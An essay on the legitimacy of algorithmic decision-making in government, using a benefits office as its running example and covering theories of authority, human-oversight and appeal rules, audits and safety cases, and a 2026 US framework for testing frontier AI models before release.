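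### Whether an accurate decision without reasons is arbitrary

Abiri argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary to people who get no reasons they can understand. Software that is right 99 times in 100 is not deciding at random, but a claimant who gets no reasons can't tell whether the decision in his case is wrong. If it is, he has no stated reasons to dispute.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, goes further, arguing that authority itself depends on people being able to verify it. He imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 100 litter constables at random, tells only those chosen, and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she didn't drop. She cannot verify that he is a constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority over her.

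The example is convincing about who may give orders, but it doesn't show that they must give reasons, since a constable with a badge could still refuse to explain himself. To support a demand for reasons, Lazar describes someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. She is less in control of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks a community that relies on models nobody understands is in a similar position. But well-tested software doesn't work by luck, as the horoscope does, so a better comparison is a patient who takes a drug that works in trials although nobody knows how. She doesn't seem to have lost control of her life.

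Lazar replies to the medical example that trials can measure whether a treatment works, and that doctors and patients usually want the same thing. But when courts use software to decide whom to detain before trial, nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released, and the court and the defendant do not usually want the same thing. The benefits office can usually find out by investigation whether a claim was fraudulent, but when it stops a payment, it saves money at the claimant's expense.

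Lazar would have the office explain which rules it applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike and who authorised it to decide. These explanations are not very technical. He thinks the office owes them mainly to the political community, which can get them through its representatives. A claimant who wants to appeal also needs an explanation of his own case, which Lazar treats as a matter of due process.

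### The case that good results do give authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought good results could justify authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises his "service conception", on which an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Suppose the office really did overpay the claimant, and he ought to return the right amount. People who do this calculation themselves get it right 70 per cent of the time, while the office's software gets it right 99 per cent of the time. He is more likely to return the right amount if he treats the office's figure as binding, and for Raz this gives the office authority over him.

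*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) names two further parts of Raz's theory, the pre-emption thesis and the independence condition. The pre-emption thesis holds that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own judgement instead of adding to it. If the claimant calculates £300 and the office calculates £340, he should pay £340 and not split the difference. The independence condition limits authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. This rules out authority over the friend's money, since adults have good reason to run their own finances even if they do it badly, but hardly anyone has a strong interest in calculating their own overpayment.

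Supporters of automation can also point out that claimants did not choose their caseworkers, who may be prejudiced and may give reasons that are only rationalisations. In the study of China's Health Code, the people most likely to face discrimination were especially likely to prefer the data model to officials. Even Abiri, in the earlier *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), calls the shift towards automated authorities inevitable and potentially desirable. If software would make five fewer mistakes in every 100 claims and the office still keeps its caseworkers, it should be able to explain to the five people affected why having a human decide mattered more than a correct decision about their rent.

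### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund calls the opposite mistake the "expert/boss fallacy", which is to conclude that people are entitled to give orders because they know more. The charity adviser whose calculations have always been right is a problem for Raz because the claimant would do well to treat her figures as binding too, but she has no right to cut his payments. Raz could answer that political authority also requires effective power, which the adviser lacks. But then a company that already dominates a market might gain the right to govern it just by governing it competently, which Lazar denies.

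Under Raz's test, an authority also has different powers over different people. An accountant who never makes a mistake with benefit rules would do no better by following the office's figure, so the figure would not bind her, even though the office claims the same authority over everyone. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* adds that Raz's theory applies only where people can judge for themselves how well the authority performs. They might not be able to judge a system far more capable than they are. This is less of a problem for benefit calculations, which an auditor can check.

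In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher examined "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He argued that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part and to understand what is happening. Systems that produce better results could therefore make a government less legitimate if they are too complicated for people to follow. He considered refusing to use such systems or finding ways for people to keep up with them, but doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

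How much influence people lose when software makes a decision depends on how they influenced it before. Citizens influence benefit decisions mainly by electing the parliament that writes the rules, so they keep this influence if software applies those rules as written. They lose more of it if the software in effect writes the rules, for example by learning from past cases which claimants to treat as suspect.

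Lazar responds to the point about human opacity by arguing that an institution can show what procedure and evidence an official used, and does not have to reveal the official's thoughts. He thinks institutions could do the same for software. He also argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply because he is a dictator. That is a strong objection to unaccountable rule, but it does not favour caseworkers over computers if both apply the same statute and the same courts can review their decisions.

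Others defend democracy by its results. Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups who deliberate together make better decisions than individual experts. If she is right, good performance and democratic authority go together, but a sufficiently capable AI system might make better decisions than these groups, which would weaken this case for democracy.

Good performance still matters when whoever is deciding has no right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that apartheid South Africa had good reason to enforce its laws against murder, although the regime was illegitimate. Similarly, if a flood closed every benefits office, a company might be justified in paying claims with its own software for a month, but this would not give it a right to continue once the offices reopened.

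### A state that delegates and a company that makes its own rules

A benefits office usually gets its right to decide from parliament. *The Death of the Legal Author* explains that legal authority always comes from a norm of a particular legal system. Software can't create such a norm by being accurate, so Robodebt would have been unlawful even if income averaging had usually produced the right figure.

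Stone and Mittelstadt accept that officials can keep using powers they legitimately hold, but think a new justification is needed when software changes who holds power or what kind of power it is. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess the risk of releasing defendants. The program gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention decisions that used to belong to the state. Johannes Himmelreich has objected that AI raises no new question of legitimacy when officials use it within systems that were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the new relationship of power is what matters, even if coercion has not increased.

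Suppose a public office uses software to score claims for fraud. Whether the resulting decisions are legitimate can depend on who chooses the cut-off score, even if the software is identical and equally accurate either way. If officials choose it under rules that parliament can change, they are using the office's own power. If the supplier chooses it and keeps its reasons secret, a private firm has decided how to weigh missed frauds against harm to honest claimants.

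A company that writes rules for its own service has no such grant of power from parliament. It has ordinary legal rights over its product, which are enough for most products. Abiri thinks they are not enough for social media platforms, search engines and leading AI developers, because their rules affect what the public can say and find out.

Governments sometimes ask these companies to enforce the law. Many governments, for example, protect platforms from liability for pirated material that the platforms remove promptly. Lazar points out that platforms therefore tend to remove too much, in effect enforcing a stricter copyright law than any parliament has passed.

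He doubts that better regulation would give platforms a full right to govern. Platforms have users in many countries, and one country's parliament cannot authorise power over people elsewhere. He also thinks that the users of a service that pervades their lives should authorise it themselves, even if their own democratic state regulates it. This claim is harder to accept, because these users have already had a say in their country's laws and it isn't obvious why they need a separate say over the service.

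Meta has tried to make its moderation more credible with the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews decisions about what people may post. Like a court, the Board publishes reasoned opinions and tries to build precedents. Under the Board's 2019 charter, the company agreed to carry out rulings on individual posts but not necessarily to follow advice on policy. Abiri thinks that procedures like these can make moderation less arbitrary, but that they cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Lazar accepts that the Board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable. He still concludes that it has no authority to govern, because it exists only because the company unilaterally decided to create it.

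An AI company could similarly publish its chatbot's rules, explain them and hear appeals. Its users would be better off, but they would still be subject to rules the company wrote. Abiri would prefer public institutions to write the most important rules. That would increase legitimacy in his sense only if people saw those institutions as representing them.

### Accepted without the right, or rejected despite it

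During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps had to use a Bluetooth system from Apple and Google to work properly on most smartphones. The two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not help health services with their manual tracing. Millions of people installed apps that used it. Lazar argues that democracies' public health authorities should have made this choice, whether or not the companies made it well. Because nearly every smartphone ran the companies' software, their decision about their own products settled the question for whole countries.

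Stone and Mittelstadt suggest several reasons why people accept automated systems whose owners have no right to such power. People stop questioning what they use every day, automated decisions seem objective, and companies keep secret how the systems work. Public approval can be badly mistaken even without AI. Volkswagen, for example, had a good reputation until the public learned of its misconduct.

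The opposite mismatch is easier to imagine than to document. Suppose parliament passes a law permitting a new system after a scandal like Robodebt. Officials set its rules in public, tests find few errors, and an independent tribunal can overturn its decisions. People who paid false debts under the old system may still not believe its letters. On Abiri's account, the new system lacks legitimacy as long as the public rejects it. For Lazar, it is enough that a reasonably competent citizen could find out that the office has the right to decide and is following the rules.

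These claimants' distrust is understandable, since the old letters looked official too. But if the office treated that distrust as proof that it had no right to use the software, it would have to go back to caseworkers who make six times as many mistakes. Publishing the error rate may not persuade people who have heard such assurances before. Seeing a neighbour appeal against a wrong decision and win might persuade them more.

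## Rules for AI deployments: oversight, reasons, appeal and evidence

Legislators and officials have written rules on who should supervise AI systems, what reasons people should get for automated decisions, how people can appeal, and how to show that a system works. Supervision should stop a caseworker from relying on a bad fraud score. Reasons and appeals help claimants find mistakes and may also make them more willing to accept correct decisions, but claimants can win an appeal only if the rules provide for one and they know they can use it. Testing can show whether the score deserves trust. A rule can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. The worst outcome is a rule that makes people more willing to accept decisions without making the decisions better.

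### Human oversight

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Under Article 14, whoever builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the office that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

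These duties do not yet apply to the benefits office. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the delay also covers AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

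The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much even when it applies. Researchers trained some of Skitka's students to expect such errors and reminded pilots of the other signs of an engine fire, but mistakes remained common in both experiments. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), add that the Act places this duty mainly on the company that builds the system, while much of the bias comes from the setting in which people use it. A supplier can put a warning on the caseworker's screen, for example, but can't reduce her load of forty files. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself. A rule could do this by requiring the office to measure how often its staff accept wrong scores and to change how they work if the figure is too high.

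*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and makes the best-known case against oversight rules in general. Some of the policies restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, but an agency can get around this by having somebody sign off on them. Others require that a person be able to override the computer, but people are bad at knowing when to do so. A third group requires "meaningful" human involvement, usually through explanations or training, which have not reliably helped people spot mistakes.

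People who override a computer's recommendation can also bring in the prejudice it was supposed to keep out. Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score with a recommendation. For defendants with a moderate score, judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation if the defendant was Black.

Green also objects that oversight rules help agencies defend their use of tools they shouldn't have bought. If the caseworker approves a wrong score, the office can blame her, although she didn't choose the tool, the cut-off or her workload. He would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal.

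His evidence is strongest against asking people to find errors using the same information as the computer, and weaker against using a caseworker who can phone the claimant or who checks only the kinds of claim the tool handles badly. In the example of 100 disagreements, the caseworker was right far more often than the tool about people with several employers. So the findings seem to favour keeping her in the process, with fewer cases to check and better ways to check them.

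Later writers have mostly accepted that a nominal overseer is of little use and have tried to specify what an effective one needs. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), list four conditions: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on one's judgement, and the right intentions. A caseworker whose manager counts how often she overrides the system has little freedom to use her formal power to do so. Laux argued in an earlier paper that the rules should reflect some distrust of overseers, for example by requiring them to give reasons and having several people make important decisions together.

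*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) draws on a workshop with advocates, officials and technical experts to examine oversight of AI in public benefits. It calls for "encircling" these systems with human oversight, which suggests having people at several stages rather than only one reviewer at the end. That would help with a scheme such as Robodebt, because reviewing individual cases could not have fixed its unlawful policy.

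These proposals all take staff time, which agencies often buy AI to save. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that a human in the loop is becoming the default answer for US policymakers. Suppose a caseworker reviews forty files in a seven-hour day, or about ten minutes for each. If the office uses its new software to raise her target to 120, she has three and a half minutes for each, but her signature would still satisfy a rule that a person must review every decision.

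Human oversight might also satisfy the public. In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, job seekers were far more likely to choose a system in which a human made the final decision, and this preference was no stronger when the system made more mistakes. Oversight rules may therefore improve the perceived legitimacy of automated decisions more than their accuracy.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

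A claimant can't object to a score if he doesn't know it was used in his case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to know about certain automated decisions and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 forbids decisions "based solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for consent, some contracts, and laws that contain suitable safeguards. A benefits office that wanted to stop payments automatically would normally need such a law.

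The word "solely" creates the loophole that Green describes, but the EU's Court of Justice has narrowed it. In December 2023 the court ruled against the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that caseworkers almost always follow could fall under Article 22, even if a caseworker signs each letter.

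A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned reasons. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might meet this requirement by saying how different data would have changed the result. This fits the experimental evidence quite well. In Henning and Langenbach's study, people rated automated letters much fairer if they said why the particular applicant had failed or what would have changed the outcome.

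The AI Act will add a duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. It also contains a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

US federal guidance has moved away from requiring notice. Abiri cites a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-24-10, which required notice, human consideration and remedies when federal agencies used AI in ways that affected people's rights. The office has since replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which sets out seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and take feedback from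 users and the public. The practices don't include a general duty to tell people that AI was involved in a decision about them, so people who have a right to appeal may not learn that they have a reason to use it.

The memorandum is stricter than Article 22 in one respect. An agency can't avoid its requirements just by adding a human reviewer, because a system counts as high-impact whenever its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. Vought presumes that systems are high-impact if they detect benefit fraud or decide whether someone remains eligible. If an agency can't meet the minimum practices, it must stop using the system.

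Small pilots, however, are exempt from the minimum practices under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations, though the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. The memorandum governs federal agencies, but state governments run many American benefit programmes. It also creates no rights that a claimant could enforce in court, so any such rights must come from other law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments.

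The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Robodebt's averaging was a rule of this kind, so a new Robodebt could fall outside the guidance. A false debt does the claimant the same harm whether it comes from machine learning or simple arithmetic, and a rule about notice and appeal would protect claimants better if it covered both.

Appeals can reveal faults that testing missed. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get, and many of them lost hours. Kevin De Liban, who co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*, was among the legal aid lawyers who sued. The litigation showed that the software did not deal properly with cerebral palsy and diabetes, and in 2018 a state judge stopped the programme because Arkansas had not followed the required procedure for adopting it. The case is good evidence that a challenge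 can expose mistakes if people have lawyers and a court can demand the details. It is weaker evidence that an appeal can do so when claimants have to write it alone, in response to a letter that gives no reasons.

### Integration, familiarity and contestation

Abiri considers publishing rules and applying them consistently only "thin" legality. He argues that a public also has to see the rules as its own, understand them and be able to challenge them. His three principles for this are integration, familiarity and contestation.

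Integration means that institutions people already regard as entitled to make rules should make the important rules for AI. For example, a company whose chatbot answers millions of people's questions about voting now largely decides which sources the chatbot uses and which questions it refuses. Under Abiri's principle, an electoral commission could consult the public, adopt rules on both, explain the compromises in them and revise them on a fixed timetable. Anyone could ask for a change, and the commission would have to reply.

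This might make the chatbot's rules more legitimate to people who respect the commission. It would do little for those who think the commission is corrupt, and Abiri accepts that no single design will work everywhere. The evidence is also thin. The studies of government AI in Thailand and Belgium suggest that people carry over their existing opinion of the government, roughly as the principle assumes, but neither study tested what happens when a public body takes over an AI system's rules from a company.

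Familiarity means that people can recognise how a system governs them and predict what it will do. In Canada's triage of visa applications, for example, applicants were comparing bank balances on Reddit to work out what officers wanted. The department could publish a short, plain-language rulebook naming the facts that matter, use the same terms in its refusal letters, and keep a dated record of changes. Abiri's test is whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what the tool does and predict outcomes well enough to act.

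A rulebook like this probably wouldn't make refusals much more acceptable, since Boulu-Reshef and Louafi found that general explanations had little effect. Its main benefit would be helping applicants send the right documents the first time. But publishing everything can also help people cheat. A benefits office can safely publish how it calculates a payment, but if it lists every signal that raises a fraud score, a gang using stolen names could use the list to avoid detection.

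Contestation is an impartial review of a decision, with a remedy if the decision was wrong. If the benefits office uses software to calculate payments, then on Abiri's account the claimant should be able to file a challenge easily and get an answer by a published deadline. The office's silence should not count as a refusal. The reviewer must be able to see both the claimant's file and how the software works. The office should also publish the outcomes of appeals and any rule changes that result.

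The last requirement may matter most, because few people appeal. Suppose the software underpays 200 people in a year, one in ten of them appeals, and reviewers correct nine appeals in ten. Only 18 people get the money they are owed. If 120 of the 200 mistakes have the same cause, such as counting one job twice, the office can correct all 120 by finding that cause after the first successful appeal and rechecking every similar claim. The tribunal decisions against individual Robodebt debts did not lead to this kind of wider correction.

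### Audits, incident reports and safety cases

Governments have reason to want more public trust in AI. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, though 66 per cent used AI regularly. Among employees who used it at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. Across populations, people seem to rely on AI a good deal more than they say they trust it.

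It isn't clear that 46 per cent is too low. The survey asked about AI in general, which includes both excellent and terrible systems, and nobody can say how much people should trust them overall. A campaign that raised the figure to 60 per cent would be harmful if it made people check AI output less. People need a way to tell which systems deserve their trust, and that requires evidence from someone other than the seller.

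Audits, in which an outsider tests a system against a standard, are one source of such evidence. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Most of the others may still have complied with the law, since it covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Job seekers therefore can't tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool, has an exempt one or is ignoring the rule. An audit requirement needs a public list of the systems it covers so that people can tell when a required audit is missing.

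Incident reports can show how a system fails in use. Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. A similar scheme would let caseworkers report wrong scores without admitting a fault to their manager. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports would not measure how often the system fails. A rise might mean that the software has got worse or that staff have become more willing to report errors, and only a random check of decisions could distinguish the two.

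Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For the benefits office, the main claim might be that no more than 1 per cent of the payments the software stops are stopped by mistake. The office would then say what evidence supports this claim and what could undermine it. If investigators examined 300 randomly chosen stopped payments and found no mistakes, the office could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. If they found three, the observed rate would be 1 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent, so the evidence would not support the claim.

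The argument must also cover changes. The office can learn little about claims under a new benefit rule from an investigation done before the rule took effect, so the case should state when the office will test again and what result would make it switch the software off. Trust based on this kind of document is specific in Lee and See's sense, because it applies to one use of one version of the system.

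A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people who produced it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so the document encouraged trust in the aircraft without providing better evidence that it was safe.

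Publicity about AI carries the same danger. Abiri cites an experiment by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) in which respondents in China considered policies, including online censorship, more legitimate if they had a proper legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect, but they too can be staged. Abiri also cites the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that organisations can win deference by displaying policies and review boards that change little in practice.

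Disclosure may also lower trust, for instance if it reveals problems that nobody fixes. A government that judges its AI rules by their effect on public trust would have a reason to avoid such disclosures, even if they help claimants. A better measure would be the number of errors found and corrected under the rules.

### AI companies as the governed party

Regulators need AI companies to cooperate as well as comply, because a developer usually knows more than any official about what its model can do. An official can demand a copy of the model, but it is much harder to get engineers to volunteer their concerns about it.

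Research on other regulated businesses suggests that fair treatment improves compliance. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that Australian nursing homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Søren Winter and Peter May (2001) asked Danish farmers about environmental rules and found that a sense of duty and the opinion of others influenced compliance about as much as fear of penalties did. Farmers' knowledge of the rules also mattered a great deal.

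*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with clean air law. Sites were more likely to keep this promise if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record.

None of these studies assigned businesses to regulators at random, and a well-run nursing home probably gets on better with its inspectors to begin with. A handful of AI companies with large legal departments may also behave differently from farmers. But the findings are fairly consistent, and they support a regulator that inspects often, tells firms what the rules are, and doesn't use threats to extract "voluntary" promises, rather than a soft one.

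The American framework for testing AI models before release is voluntary on paper. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that the government acted out of concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could expose vulnerabilities in critical computer systems. The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with it to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or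 permitting.

The government argues that a model that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them or criminals exploit them, and that early access gives defenders a head start. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which could hardly protect themselves alone. It also presents the voluntary design as a way to gain this security without "overly burdensome regulation" of an industry that the government wants to lead the world.

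Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

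Conner regards the result as licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). But a White House official quoted in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

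OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, so its agreement is little evidence of whether it thought the government was entitled to ask. A claimant who repays a debt because he fears the bailiff is in a similar position. "Licensing" may be too generous a name for the arrangement, since a licensing law normally states what an applicant must show, how long the decision can take and which court can overturn it.

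The public can't check any of this, because the framework is secret. The administration finalised it in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the non-profit's lawsuit to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reports that the government withheld all 30 records, partly on national security grounds.

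National security is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them could help attackers, and developers might train their models to do badly on them. It is a much weaker reason to hide who makes the decision, under what law and by what deadline, and how a company can object.

The secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The large companies therefore know the rules and had more chance to be heard. A small developer can't judge whether officials are treating it the same way as its competitors. By Tyler's standards, the process is weak on neutrality. The Danish study also suggests that people find it hard to follow rules they haven't seen.

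It is also difficult for outsiders to tell whether the action against Mythos was a security measure or a reprisal, because the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether to call the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Published criteria would protect the government too, because it could show that it had applied them.

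The evidence doesn't show that the framework has failed. The government seems to have obtained the early access and the delays it wanted, and no study has measured how openly developers now talk to officials. But a company that expects a frank warning to lead to a ban might look less hard for dangerous abilities or delay reporting them, and officials couldn't observe this. Short and Toffel's results make such behavior plausible but don't show that it is happening.

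Making the scheme mandatory could be fairer to companies than leaving it voluntary. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order laid the basis for workable regulation but should have required companies to take part. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry longed for the kind of regulation they had under President Biden. Companies' complaints are weak evidence, since companies naturally prefer rules they can live with, but it is significant that some would accept more regulation in return for knowing what the rules were. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. The government could then act against a dangerous model, and the company could appeal.

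### What the benefits office would need

The caseworker needs to know which claims the fraud score gets wrong. If she knows that the score is right about only 30 per cent of disputed claims involving several employers, she knows when to doubt it, which she can't learn from a general warning about automation bias. She also needs time to read those files, a telephone, and a manager who doesn't hold overrides against her. If the office can't provide these, it should stop describing her signature as a safeguard.

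The claimant needs a letter that tells him a score played a part in the decision, shows the calculation in his own case and identifies which fact would change the result. If his employer paid him two months' wages at once, he should be able to see that the office counted both in one month. If he objects, he needs a deadline for the answer, a reviewer who did not make the first decision and the right to appeal to a tribunal after that. His payments should normally continue until someone has looked at his objection, since a correct answer in four months will not help him pay this month's rent.

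The office needs a legal basis for the decision before it needs better software. It must also be able to get data from its supplier, and have the authority to change the cut-off or switch the system off. Some of its needs conflict with those of the other two. It bought the score to save money, and each file the caseworker reads properly reduces the saving. Managers may also prefer not to know how many payments they have wrongly stopped, because they would then have to repay the money.

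If the office could afford only one of these measures at first, investigating randomly chosen claims each month would probably be the best choice, as long as the sample included claims that the score had not flagged. The caseworker would learn where the score fails, and a tribunal could compare the results with the supplier's figures. The investigators would also find honest people who had lost their payments and never appealed.
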